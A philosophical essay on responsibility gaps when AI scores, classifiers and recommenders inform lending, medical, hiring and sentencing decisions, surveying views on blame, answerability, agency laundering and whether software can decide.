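In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) dispute Sparrow's claim that machines cannot be responsible. They compare Travis, a human taxi driver who cares only about profit, with Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the goal of maximising profit. Travis finds a man lying in a narrow lane at night and runs him over, because stopping would cost money and his passengers aren't looking. Tesber registers the same facts and does the same thing. They argue that if Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to the man, so is Tesber. They understand indifference as the absence of certain basic desires for what is right or good, and they hold that an agent is blameworthy when that absence explains the harm it does.

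They discuss the objection that a car is indifferent only in a metaphorical sense. A stone also lacks any desire for the good, but nobody blames a stone that falls on someone. The argument therefore works only if Tesber has desires of some kind, and it is debatable whether a programmed goal is a desire.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not solve the problem for Sparrow's officer or designers. The blame that Altehenger and colleagues have in mind consists of a negative moral judgement and disapproval. They acknowledge that it does not imply that the machine deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation. Sparrow's premise was about punishment, so their argument does not refute it.

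A credit model is also a poorer candidate for blame than a taxi. It has no goal of refusing anyone, and it gives the same 10 per cent whether the lender grants or refuses the loan. Altehenger and colleagues point out that blaming a machine can still be a useful form of protest. But the agency and the bank would lose nothing if rejected applicants directed their anger only at the algorithm. Lang and colleagues borrow the term "agency laundering" for when people hand a decision they have already made to a machine and then claim a clean conscience.

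### Blaming the organisation

Unlike a model, a bank can apologise, pay compensation and change its rules. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued that some organisations are agents in their own right, partly because an organisation can reach a decision that none of its members supports. Suppose a credit committee lends only if the score is reliable, the applicant's income is secure and the business plan is sound. It votes on each condition separately:

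| | Score reliable? | Income secure? | Plan sound? | Lend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the bank makes a loan that all three members think it should refuse. If the loan ruins the borrower, each member can truthfully say they opposed it. Himmelreich notes that responsibility gaps are a problem for groups as well as machines, and quotes Pettit's description of a "deficit in the accounting books". Blaming the bank for how it makes decisions is one way to close the gap.

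According to Altehenger and colleagues, List concludes that artificial agents could be responsible in the way that group agents are. He also thinks society should tolerate new kinds of AI only if it can fill whatever responsibility gaps they create. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller disagree, at least about military AI, and would tolerate a gap if the benefits were large enough.

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) makes the strongest version of the point about organisations, arguing that any gap comes from institutions' deliberate or negligent choices and not from the technology itself. This describes many cases well, such as a bank that buys scores without asking how often they are wrong. It is too strong as a general rule, because an institution can take every reasonable precaution and still cause harm. Blaming institutions also has drawbacks, because a fine on a bank falls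 partly on shareholders and customers who did nothing wrong, and managers may be happy to let the bank pay for their mistakes.

Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, spreads responsibility more widely, drawing on the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Iris Marion Young. Apel held that everyone who takes part in public discussion shares responsibility for identifying problems and making sure someone deals with them. Young, writing about sweatshops, held that everyone who takes part in an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it, according to their position and power. Young included the victims, who often know the system best.

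In lending, Buddeberg's notion of shared responsibility would extend to regulators, customers who benefit from cheap loans and even the applicants whom scoring puts at a disadvantage. It gives them all a reason to reform credit scoring even when nobody has done anything blameworthy. It is less useful to a rejected applicant who wants to know whom to complain to, but Buddeberg presents it as an addition to individual liability, so she can leave that question to others.

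### Four gaps or too many answers

So far "the gap" has mostly meant an absence of anyone to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four problems:

- In a culpability gap, nobody is fittingly to blame for a harm. This is the gap that Matthias and Sparrow describe.
- In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain to themselves or others why they acted as they did. This is close to a lack of answerability.
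- In a public accountability gap, officials cannot explain the decisions of public bodies to citizens.
- In an active responsibility gap, the people who build and use a system lack the awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm.

Closing one of these gaps may leave the others open. If the bank compensates the applicant who lost the bakery, it may still be unable to explain the score. A judge who relies on a proprietary risk score may be willing to take the blame for a sentence but unable to tell the public how the probability was calculated. Himmelreich's point about controlling a risk applies mainly to culpability.

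In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener thinks that AI leaves too many people answerable for harm, not too few, as is usually feared. In his view, a person must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind, even if they were not at fault. Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own, meets both conditions. He owes the child's parents an account of what happened and would wrong them by walking away as though it had nothing to do with him.

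Kiener applies this to a self-driving car that crashes in fog. The software classified a brief gap in the fog as a clear road and sped up, and the owner had fitted fuel-saving tyres with less grip. Neither the acceleration nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that the engineer and the owner must both answer for the whole crash, because each person's responsibility does not shrink as more people share it. By the same reasoning, the telephone company, the agency and the bank would all have to answer to the baker.

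The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people cannot be answerable for a harm they had no opportunity to avoid. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) reply in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that someone who had no chance to prevent a harm at the time may have had an earlier chance to take precautions. They regard having many responsible people as a practical problem about whom to ask first, and they leave open who should pay compensation.

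Kiener's account settles who has to respond to the victim but is less specific about what they must be able to say. He allows an answer as short as "I did my best" and does not require a detailed explanation, so the baker could get a sincere reply from all three companies and still not learn where the 10 per cent came from.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in war. They propose that, if nobody is already responsible, a person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer to accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This is the "blank check" from the earlier example of the bank's head of credit.

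A promise can create duties. The head of credit would have to apologise, explain and perhaps resign, and the bank might have to pay. It is less clear that a promise can make someone blameworthy. A person who offers to take the blame for a colleague's theft does not become a thief. Promising to accept responsibility can therefore provide someone to answer and someone to pay, but not the culprit Sparrow was looking for. The public may also be poorly served if a highly paid executive accepts responsibility but faces no consequences when things go wrong.

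Lang and colleagues prefer to divide responsibility, drawing on Kiener's earlier argument that people can take on responsibility by declaring that they do, even when they were not at fault. Hospitals and clinicians would take responsibility for explaining a tool's results and making amends after an error, and developers for anticipating errors and preventing their repetition. Lang and colleagues consider it praiseworthy to accept these responsibilities. They think refusing is wrong, though not blameworthy, because everyone involved chose the tool knowing what it would leave unexplained.

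This seems hard on doctors, who may have a duty to use the more accurate tool and then have to bear a burden for having used it. Lang and colleagues accept that this is harsh but reply that sharing the burden makes it easier to bear. Goetze reaches a similar position by comparing developers and bank employees to parents, who apologise for a child's behaviour and try to put things right even when they could not have prevented it. On that view, a bank that cannot explain its software's decisions should replace the software.

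Danaher has argued that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. His 2022 article on tragic choices considers decisions in which every option does serious wrong to someone, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator. Having to choose can be a heavy burden, which people might avoid by handing the choice to a machine. In earlier work, summarised by Oimann and Tollon, he described a less welcome consequence. People want to punish someone when things go badly, but when a machine is involved, there may be nobody who deserves it.

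A responsibility gap has little to recommend it in lending. Refusing a loan to someone with a 12 per cent chance of default is an ordinary business decision, and the loan officer needs no protection from responsibility for it. The applicant has good reason to want someone to answer for the refusal.

### When the algorithm supplies only a probability

The machines in Matthias's and Sparrow's arguments act by themselves. In the loan case a person acts, and both philosophers accept that human involvement can prevent a responsibility gap. Matthias discusses a program that looks for lung cancer in images of cells. He calls having an expert check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it the "trivial solution", and rejects it only because the program is meant for places that have no expert. Sparrow concedes that his problem does not arise while a human operator approves every use of lethal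 force, but he expects the speed of battle to push armies to remove the operator.

The argument may still apply to some scores. Matthias also says that people cannot supervise a machine that has information they lack, and a loan officer who has never seen the agency's data is in that position. Whether the officer's presence helps depends on what the bank knows about the score.

Suppose the score is calibrated and the bank refuses 1,000 applicants who each have a 12 per cent probability of default. About 880 of them would have repaid. Nobody can tell which ones, but the board could have worked out the number before it refused anyone. These needless refusals result from the threshold the board chose, not from unpredictable behaviour by a machine. The board is to blame for them unless it can justify that choice, in which case nobody is to blame.

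Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap excludes the justified case, though a defender of the argument might call it a gap because 880 people lost out and nobody is to blame. His definition requires that an artificial agent does something for which nobody is responsible, and that a person who had done the same thing would have been responsible. The first condition fails because a score does not refuse anyone. The second fails because nobody would have blamed a careful officer for making just as many mistakes when assessing the same 1,000 people by hand, so the algorithm has not removed any blame that would otherwise have existed.

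Himmelreich's reply fails for individual loans when the score is opaque and its reliability is unknown. If the officer cannot tell whether "10 per cent" means that 10 or 30 in 100 such applicants default, the board does not know the risk and so cannot be said to have chosen it. But the board did choose to rely on a score that nobody had shown to be reliable, which is ordinary negligence, like lending without checking payslips.

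The responsibility gap argument is hardest for a lender to answer when the lender's ignorance is blameless. Suppose the agency tested its model properly, but the economy then changed, and borrowers given a 5 per cent chance of default now default 9 per cent of the time. A bank with 1,000 such loans should soon notice. A credit union with 100 such loans will see about nine defaults instead of five. Even a perfectly calibrated score would produce nine or more defaults about 6 per cent of the time, so the credit union cannot be sure that the score is wrong.

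For a while, a bad score could do harm without anyone being at fault. The agency can shorten that period by collecting results from all its clients, and it becomes blameworthy if it neglects to. Needless refusals would take longer to catch, because lenders can't see which refusals were needless.

### The radiologist who defers

Some medical tools have a known error rate but produce their results in ways that nobody can follow. Lang and colleagues mention a Google system for breast cancer screening that was trained on 91,000 mammograms. It missed 9.4 per cent fewer cancers than American radiologists typically did. But it also missed some cancers that all six radiologists in a test had found, and its developers could not explain why it labelled a particular image as it did.

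Lang and colleagues' central example is a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI tool, which has a better record than he does, reports with high confidence that it is benign. He has disagreed with the tool several times before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. Without the tool, he would have trusted his own judgement. They think he bears some but not all of the responsibility, and that the rest belongs to nobody because the tool can bear none.

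The case looks different if the tool reports a probability. Suppose it gives a 3 per cent chance that the tumour is malignant, and that missing a cancer is 99 times as bad as doing a needless biopsy. The threshold for a biopsy is then 1 per cent, so the radiologist should recommend one even if he accepts the tool's figure and agrees that the tumour is probably benign. If the tool reports 3 per cent as "benign", the people who set that cutoff have in effect decided against the biopsy, and they should be held responsible for that decision.

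Suppose the tool reports 0.5 per cent, which is below the threshold. Even if the tool is calibrated, that figure is an average over many patients, including some whose scans would worry nobody. Among patients whose scans worry an experienced radiologist, the rate could be well above 1 per cent. His earlier mistakes are weak evidence against this, because a radiologist who is right in a quarter of such disagreements would still be wrong five times in a row nearly a quarter of the time.

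The hospital could find out by recording what happened to patients when its radiologists and the tool disagreed. If fewer than 1 per cent of the patients whom only the radiologist suspected of having cancer turned out to have it, deferring to the tool was reasonable and the death was a misfortune. If nobody kept records, the hospital was taking a risk it had not measured. Until it has those records, it could ask a second radiologist to settle disagreements, although Lang and colleagues warn that the second may share the weaknesses that misled the first.

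So the gap in blame is smaller than the example suggests, but explanation remains a problem. The developers can report how often the tool is wrong, but they cannot say why it misread this tumour or ensure it will not misread a similar one. Alex London points out that medicine was opaque before AI, since doctors often cannot explain how they reached an overall impression of a patient, and they prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work. That is a good reason not to blame a doctor merely for using an opaque tool. Still, a colleague can ask a doctor what she noticed in a scan, and both may learn from an imperfect answer.

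Buddeberg argues that when nobody understands how a system reached its result, the person between the system and those affected cannot justify the result and can at best explain why people use the system. The radiologist could tell the patient's family how accurate the tool was, how large a risk the hospital had accepted and why it thought the risk worth taking, but he could not explain why the tool had classified this tumour as benign.

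## When a decision made with a score is still one's own

Someone can sign a decision and take the blame for it even though it expresses another person's values. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap. It occurs when the value judgements behind a tool strongly influence a decision and the decision-maker has never endorsed them.

His example is Susan, a recruiter at a large company who has many applications for one job. If she reads them all herself, she judges candidates by what she values on the company's behalf. She wants a diverse staff and a balance of men and women, but sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first. She likes a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. The choice is hers because it expresses these judgements.

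But Susan is short of time, so she uses a program that ranks applicants by useful skills and recommends the promising ones. She understands roughly how it works, but she doesn't know how much weight it gives to work experience compared with education, or how an applicant's stated commitment to diversity affects the ranking. If she follows the recommendation, the company may hire someone because of priorities she does not share. Zeiser thinks the decision is then less hers, although she made the final choice.

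Over-reliance is a different problem, in which people trust a tool too much and miss its errors. Checking for errors would not help Susan if her program had every fact about the applicants right but ranked ten years' experience above a better degree, when she would have done the opposite.

It may also be clear who is to blame. If Susan uses the program carelessly and turns away good people, she deserves blame for that. In interviews with British healthcare staff for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a doctor who signs treatment orders asked how much of the blame for bad AI advice falls on the developers. No answer to that question would show whether a treatment reflected the doctor's own view of how much risk a patient should take.

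### Three remedies and their limits

One remedy is to show Susan the program's values so that she can endorse or reject them. Zeiser does not think it is enough that Susan happens to share them, because the choice does not express her judgement unless she knows what the program rewards.

Current methods of explanation only partly provide this knowledge. A heat map can show a doctor which part of a scan influenced a diagnosis, but the doctor still has to work out whether that part should have mattered. Zeiser therefore prefers models simple enough for users to understand directly, where such models are possible. Even then, Susan may read the program's priorities and disagree with them.

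His next remedy is to let her adjust them. He cites a proposal for medical software that adapts to each patient's values. One patient might accept severe side effects for a few more months of life, while another might not. This works best when people state or select their own priorities. Adjustment is much harder with a tool like the breast cancer neural network, which predicts the therapy other physicians would choose. The network learned from many physicians' decisions, and it is hard to say which values those decisions share, so there is no obvious setting to change.

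An organisation also has to decide whose values the settings should express. If every loan officer could choose a threshold, two applicants with the same score might get different answers depending on who handled the application, so a bank has good reason to forbid this. A decision to refuse a loan then expresses the board's values, and there need be no gap in responsibility as long as the board chose the threshold deliberately.

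The remaining remedy is to have the tool only describe, as when an agency reports just a probability of default. This removes most of the problem, but developers still make value judgements before anyone sets a threshold. Zeiser mentions commercial programs that classify faces by gender. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that these were wrong most often about darker-skinned women, largely because the training data represented them poorly. A company that used such a program would treat those women worse without having decided that errors about them mattered less.

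Zeiser thinks this affects ownership because how people establish facts also reflects who they are. Some want to be very sure before they act, or take particular care not to disadvantage marginalised groups. A careful judge who relies on a carelessly built risk score will hand down less careful sentences without choosing to.

This matters more when the hidden judgement changes the outcome. Suppose the agency counts any payment more than a month late as a default, while the bank cares only about loans that are never repaid. The agency reports a 12 per cent chance of default for one applicant, whose chance of never repaying is only 4 per cent. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the bank refuses a loan that it would have granted by its own definition. For another applicant the two figures are 3 and 1 per cent, so the bank lends under either definition.

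### Disagreeing with the system

Baum, Mantel and colleagues discuss blame rather than authorship in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), but they also conclude that a person needs more than a system's output. In their example, a human resources manager called Herbert thinks that April, a Black woman, is one of the three best applicants for a management job. She has excellent grades from Yale, relevant experience and a useful foreign language. His company's software, which a trustworthy watchdog has accredited, leaves her out of its top three without explanation.

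The software may be biased against Black women, or it may have detected that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so Baum and colleagues argue that his decision will be arbitrary whether he keeps her or drops her.

His ignorance also affects whether he is to blame. People can know what they are doing under one description but not another. Someone who flips a switch knows that they are turning on a light, but may have no way of knowing that they are also electrocuting a neighbour. Herbert likewise knows that he is rejecting April, but may be unable to know that he is discriminating against her. If so, he is not to blame for the discrimination, and having a person make the final decision has not given the company anyone to hold responsible for it.

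Baum and colleagues therefore want software to give its reasons, by which they mean the information that helped to determine its output. They do not claim that the software is aware of anything. With those reasons, Herbert could find out which of two kinds of disagreement he faces:

- In a disagreement of fact, he and the system have different information or assign different probabilities to the same thing. For example, Herbert may believe that April has more relevant experience than her rivals, while the system's data show that she has less. He can check.
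- In a disagreement of relation, they have the same facts but differ about how those facts bear on the decision. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system stops counting the degree in April's favour and also treats the bribe as evidence against her integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees about the degree but thinks that a rich, well-connected family would be good for the company.

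Checking facts cannot settle the disagreement about the bribe. Explanations commonly state what would have changed the output, but that would not be enough either. If Herbert learns that the system would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he still does not know whether the bribe only cancelled the value of her degree or also counted against her. Zeiser considers disagreements about values especially important for ownership, because a system can get all the facts right and still promote priorities its user rejects.

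Even without an explanation, however, Herbert need not decide arbitrarily. Baum and colleagues concede that he could sometimes use past performance to decide whether to trust the system or himself. But they reply that the two may have equally good records, or that nobody can establish the records, since it is hard to know whether a company hired the best applicant. Even then, he can compare the consequences of each possible mistake. Interviewing April might take an hour, while excluding her might mean the company loses its best manager, so he has a good reason to interview her even though the disagreement remains unresolved.

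They also argue that a system's advice is pointless when it agrees with the person. But a doctor who is fairly sure of a diagnosis may not be sure enough to operate until an independent test confirms it.

An explanation will not always settle the decision either. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) points out that reasons do not always favour a single option. Herbert might understand the system perfectly and still have two candidates with different strengths, neither better overall. He would have to choose by his own priorities, and the choice would be his in exactly the sense that interests Zeiser.

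### What a bare probability leaves out

A loan officer who receives only a number has less information than Baum and colleagues would like. If the officer thought the loan was safe and the agency reports a 12 per cent probability of default, the two disagree about the facts, but the number does not show why.

Suppose that the applicant has a long contract to supply a supermarket, and that borrowers who repay are twice as likely to have such a contract as borrowers who default. If nothing in the agency's data reflects the contract, the officer should halve the odds of default, from 12:88 to 6:88. The probability of default falls to about 6 per cent, so with a threshold of 10 per cent the officer should lend. If the agency has already taken the contract into account, the probability is still 12 per cent and the officer should refuse.

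A list of the information behind the score would do much to settle this, even without an explanation of how the model works. In the earlier example of the baker, the list would have included an unpaid telephone bill, and the baker could have told the officer that it belonged to someone else.

The philosopher Babushkina argues in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe* that people have a duty to ask such questions before they act. She describes AI as a plug that takes over part of a person's reasoning. In her example, you are deciding whether to adopt an animal you cannot see, and your only evidence is an AI system's output, say 97 per cent "dog". The system's makers advertise a high success rate. But every picture of a wolf it was trained on had snow in the background, and it classifies animals by the background, so it could easily mistake a wolf on grass for a dog.

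Babushkina thinks that philosophers have paid too much attention to who is to blame if the animal a parent brings home turns out to be a wolf. A responsible parent would ask beforehand how to avoid bringing a wolf home. Someone can be willing to take the blame and still do nothing to prevent the harm. She therefore holds that anyone who uses an AI output in a moral decision must evaluate whether it is a good reason to act, and that it would not be enough to say afterwards that the system seemed reliable.

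She concludes that people should never use AI in decisions without some additional way of checking the truth. This is too strict as a general rule. She argues partly that a neural network cannot guarantee a correct answer, but neither can most of the evidence that doctors and lenders use. A more practical test, suggested by the snow example, is whether the present case resembles those on which someone has checked the system. A loan officer could apply this test to an applicant who has just moved from abroad and whose records are unlike those of the agency's other borrowers. The stakes also matter. Even if the 97 per cent figure is right, a 3 per cent chance that the animal is a wolf is enough reason to phone the shelter before adopting it.

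### Using a tool to disown a decision

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, give a detailed account of agency laundering, described earlier as passing off one's own decision as a machine's. It can also be done without a machine. In their example, the chair of a university department wants to abolish its courses on phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning released. The chair has the authority to do so but fears angering the colleagues who teach them. So the chair appoints a committee of people who are certain to abolish the courses, then says the decision was the committee's.

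On their definition, people launder their agency when:

1. they are morally responsible for some area;
2. they ensure that another person, process or tool helps to bring about what happens there;
3. they present it as neutral, reliable or otherwise suitable;
4. in doing so they obscure their own part;
5. as a result, they fail to account properly for what they are responsible for.

The last condition excludes honest delegation. If the chair appoints a committee out of a commitment to departmental democracy, there is no laundering, even if the chair expects the same result. The chair then owes colleagues an explanation only for delegating, and can give it openly.

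A bank could easily present its own decision to refuse a loan as a rating agency's. Suppose the bank's board has set a cutoff of 8 per cent, and an applicant with a 10 per cent probability of default asks why he was refused. The branch replies that it refused the loan because of an independent agency's objective score. But the agency reported only the probability, and the board decided that 10 per cent was too high. The reply directs the applicant to the agency, which cannot explain the cutoff.

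Rubel and colleagues describe a case in Houston, where the school district used a statistical system called EVAAS to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The district defended the system by saying that it reliably measured students' progress, which is different from measuring how much each teacher contributed to that progress. In 2014 the American Statistical Association noted that most studies found that teachers had only a small effect on the test scores such systems use. The district told teachers that they were losing their jobs because they were ineffective, but the scores could not establish that they were.

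By contrast, Rubel and colleagues do not think the Wisconsin courts laundered their agency in the case of Eric Loomis. The sentencing judge referred to a COMPAS score but also gave other reasons for the sentence, and the state's supreme court insisted that such scores need independent support. Rubel and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have chosen those reasons to fit the score. If so, the sentence was less the judge's own than it appeared, and the problem was closer to Susan's.

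They add that claiming a responsibility gap can itself be a form of laundering. Suppose a manufacturer sells a learning toy without fully testing whether it could knock over a small child. If a child gets hurt and the manufacturer replies that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, the manufacturer diverts attention from its decision to sell the toy.

### Experts have hidden values too

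Doctors have long relied on pathologists, and judges on psychiatrists, without being able to inspect every value judgement behind the advice. Few people would say that a treatment is less the doctor's decision because a pathologist examined the sample. It is therefore fair to ask what is new about relying on an algorithm.

*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) takes the conventional view that designers are responsible for how an AI system performs and the treating physician for acting on its output. Physicians interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* also said that accountability ultimately remained with them, even though they did not fully control the systems. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that scientific research done entirely by people is uncertain too, so requiring full transparency before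 trusting an AI system's output may be asking too much.

Zeiser accepts that people must rely on others' judgement, but he argues that machine learning involves value judgements at many stages, and that developers often make them by intuition instead of by a formal method. He cites a source that calls practices such as choosing a model's inputs a "dark art" that is hard to find in textbooks. This contrast is not very convincing, because an experienced pathologist's sense that a cell looks wrong is also hard to find in a textbook, and developers can at least write down what data they used and what they trained the model to predict.

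Two other differences seem more important. First, a pathologist can answer questions about a particular case. Second, experts differ from one another, so a judge who hears from many psychiatrists will notice that some are more cautious than others and can allow for it. If every bank in a country buys its scores from one agency, loan officers have nothing to compare the scores with, and the agency's definition of default affects every applicant. But some experts explain themselves badly, and a bank could buy scores from two agencies, so these are differences of degree.

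This fits Zeiser's suggestion that ownership comes in degrees. A decision is more one's own the better one understands the tool and the closer its values are to one's own. He leaves open which decisions require a high degree of ownership. It probably matters little whether a routine loan refusal expresses the officer's personal values, provided it expresses the bank's. It matters more when a doctor advises a dying patient about whether to continue treatment.

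People's sense of responsibility may be a poor guide to how much of a decision is theirs. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth et al., 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system let them choose from six, four, two or only one action, depending on their group. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People with only one action available felt less responsible than the others, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six, even though the system had ruled out four of their options.

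The participants were not experts and no real drone crashed, so professionals might react differently. But if loan officers react the same way, a bank could allow them only to refuse an applicant or refer the case to a manager, and they might feel as responsible for a refusal as if they had been free to grant the loan.

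## The case that a human must decide and answer

A well-known argument for leaving decisions to people comes from a slide in a 1979 IBM presentation, which Goetze quotes on the Blog of the APA. It starts from the claim that "a computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer "must never make a management decision". The conclusion follows only with a further premise, which the slide leaves out:

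1. Nobody can hold a computer accountable.
2. Whoever makes a management decision must be someone whom others can hold accountable.
3. So a computer must never make a management decision.

Most philosophers accept that nobody can hold today's computers accountable, though Altehenger and colleagues think a machine could deserve a limited kind of blame. The unstated premise that whoever is accountable for a decision must have made it is less secure. Perhaps someone should be accountable for every refused loan, but a bank could let software refuse loans and have its head of credit answer for the refusals. Goetze accepts something similar when he compares developers and bank employees to parents.

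A defender of the slide might reply that a decision is easier to challenge when a person made it. In one of Goetze's examples, a student with no credit history may qualify for a special offer. An adviser at a branch can take this into account if the applicant mentions being a student, but software that never asks about it can't. A refused applicant can also ask the adviser for reasons, dispute them and complain to a supervisor. Goetze points out that these advantages do not depend on how accurate the software is. But they show only that the bank should employ someone who can listen to applicants and reopen their cases, and that person need not have made the original decision.

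But the person who answers does need some control. It would be unfair to blame the head of credit for the refusals if she had no say in which scores the bank buys or where it sets the threshold, and could not stop the software. So accountability requires people to make some decisions, such as whether to adopt the software and keep using it. The phrase "management decision" describes these choices better than the refusal of a single 10,000-euro loan.

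### Can software decide at all?

Digital humanists go further than the slide and deny that software makes decisions at all. Staudacher, in *Digital humanism*, describes the movement's central idea as human authorship. People author their own lives because they can weigh the reasons for and against an action and follow those they find better. That ability makes them both free and responsible. Today's AI systems pursue goals that people have set, and they cannot question those goals.

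In *Digital Humanism*, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld (2022) argue that no formula can weigh moral reasons. A request is a reason to help someone, even if helping someone else would do more good. A commitment is a reason to keep it. A teacher has duties to her own pupils that she does not have to other children. Such reasons can conflict, as when a school catches fire while the teacher's own child is in the next classroom and she has to choose between her duties as a teacher and as a parent. The two dominant ethical theories tell people either to produce the best consequences or to act only on principles that everyone could follow. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld think that neither theory can handle the complexity of these reasons, and they conclude that only human beings can deliberate morally.

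A machine might be able to weigh such reasons well even without a simple formula, because a learning system can pick up patterns from thousands of human judgements without anyone writing down a rule. Nida-Rümelin replies in *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI* that a machine would only be simulating judgement. He relies on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which someone who knows no Chinese follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols. The answers convince a Chinese speaker outside, but the person in the room understands none of them. Even if Searle is right about understanding, his example does not show that the lack of it makes the answers worse. A loan applicant who wants a correct assessment might not mind whether the bank's computer understands it.

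Staudacher also argues that algorithms cannot decide anything, because the outcome of a real decision is not known beforehand, whereas a programmer or a training process has already fixed the rules an algorithm follows. This argument would rule out many human decisions too. When a loan officer applies the board's 8 per cent cutoff to an applicant who scores 10 per cent, the outcome is just as certain. An honest judge decides to turn down a bribe even if everyone who knows her could have predicted it.

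Nida-Rümelin denies that people work like machines. He argues that beings whose behaviour was fully determined could never produce anything genuinely new, and that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that human thought is not algorithmic. Neither argument is convincing. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some statements undecided, but he did not prove that people can settle them all. And since at least 1996, when a program settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem more than sixty years old, computers have found proofs that had eluded mathematicians.

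The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum drew a more useful distinction, between deciding and choosing, in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In his terms, deciding is calculation, which people can program a computer to do, while choosing takes judgement, which he thought nobody could reduce to calculation. He used "decide" in almost the opposite way from Staudacher. Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, an early chatbot, and it alarmed him how readily people confided in it. He thought there were tasks that people should not give to computers even if computers could do them. When his colleague John McCarthy asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing", Weizenbaum found the question itself obscene.

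Weizenbaum distinguishes deciding, which a computer can do, from choosing, which a person has to do. In the loan example, comparing a score of 12 per cent with a threshold of 10 per cent is deciding, while judging that a default is nine times as bad as a repaid loan is good is choosing. If the bank trained software to predict which threshold its board would set, the software would copy values the board held in the past, and someone would still have to choose to keep following them. It is less clear how often people need to make that choice again.

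Digital humanists also make practical demands that do not depend on their theory of decisions. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld describe a dispute over debits in which a company's software sent a customer notices and then letters threatening legal action. The dispute ended only when a telephone call reached a real person. The letters implied that someone at the company was responsible for them, but the company later admitted that there was no such person. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld want companies to label messages written by software and want everyone to have a right to speak to a human being. A bank could meet both demands and still automate its refusals.

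### Attention to the individual case

The computer scientist Reuben Binns argues in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022) that individual justice requires human judgement. He defines individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases, whereas a model trained on past cases can only generalise. He recognises that this kind of justice can conflict with others, such as treating similar people consistently.

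But people generalise too. A loan officer who approves an applicant because the applicant has a long contract with a supermarket is relying on the belief that borrowers with such contracts usually repay. Huq (2020) adds in *A Right to a Human Decision* that software can use evidence about the individual, and a person can rely on statistics.

Huq does think that generalising can be a problem when the question is what someone has already done. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen 90 per cent of the time, so its owner, who is out of the room, can be 90 per cent confident that the screen is blue now. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. If the screen had been another colour, the friend would have noticed, but the owner's evidence would have been the same. Huq connects this to deterrence, arguing that if the authorities punish people because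 of the group they belong to, nobody in the group has a reason to behave better.

He considers this much less important for predictions, such as credit scores. A bank can reasonably refuse a loan because 12 per cent of similar borrowers default. But if it accused an applicant of forging his payslips because 90 per cent of similar applicants had forged theirs, the applicant could fairly object that the bank would have accused him even if his payslips were genuine.

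A person may also notice relevant facts that nobody thought to include in the data. Suppose an applicant missed three payments because she was in a coma after a road accident. A loan officer can see that this reveals little about whether she will repay, but a scoring model that records only missed payments cannot take the coma into account. The officer may not have this advantage over a language model that is given the applicant's letter explaining what happened. Huq would improve the data in such cases, because correcting decisions one at a time may delay a proper repair. But the applicant needs the loan now, and the bank can correct her case while the scoring agency improves its model.

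### Judgement by someone who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that people should be judged only by those who could one day be in their position. Such a judge can think "there but for the grace of God go I", and judgement becomes a form of self-rule. Their main example is the criminal jury, made up of citizens who might themselves stand trial. They suggest that the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until robots can also be defendants.

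In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role reversal is a means to other ends, which a society with AI judges might achieve differently. One such end might be to discourage cruelty. Legislators who wrote the rules for an automated court would have a reason to make them humane if they could end up before it themselves. Role reversal might then be necessary only while the judges are human.

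In practice, people who make decisions about others often don't face the same risk themselves. A wealthy judge is unlikely ever to be charged with benefit fraud, and a loan officer with a secure salary may never have trouble borrowing. The argument that decision-makers should share this risk is also weaker for banks than for juries, because a bank that refuses a loan is declining a deal rather than governing anyone.

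Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that role reversal makes mercy easier, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate. Their view has some force. If a court programmed its software to shorten the sentence of every defendant who met certain conditions, those defendants would be entitled to shorter sentences, and the reductions would no longer be mercy. If the software shortened sentences at random, the reductions would be a lottery rather than mercy.

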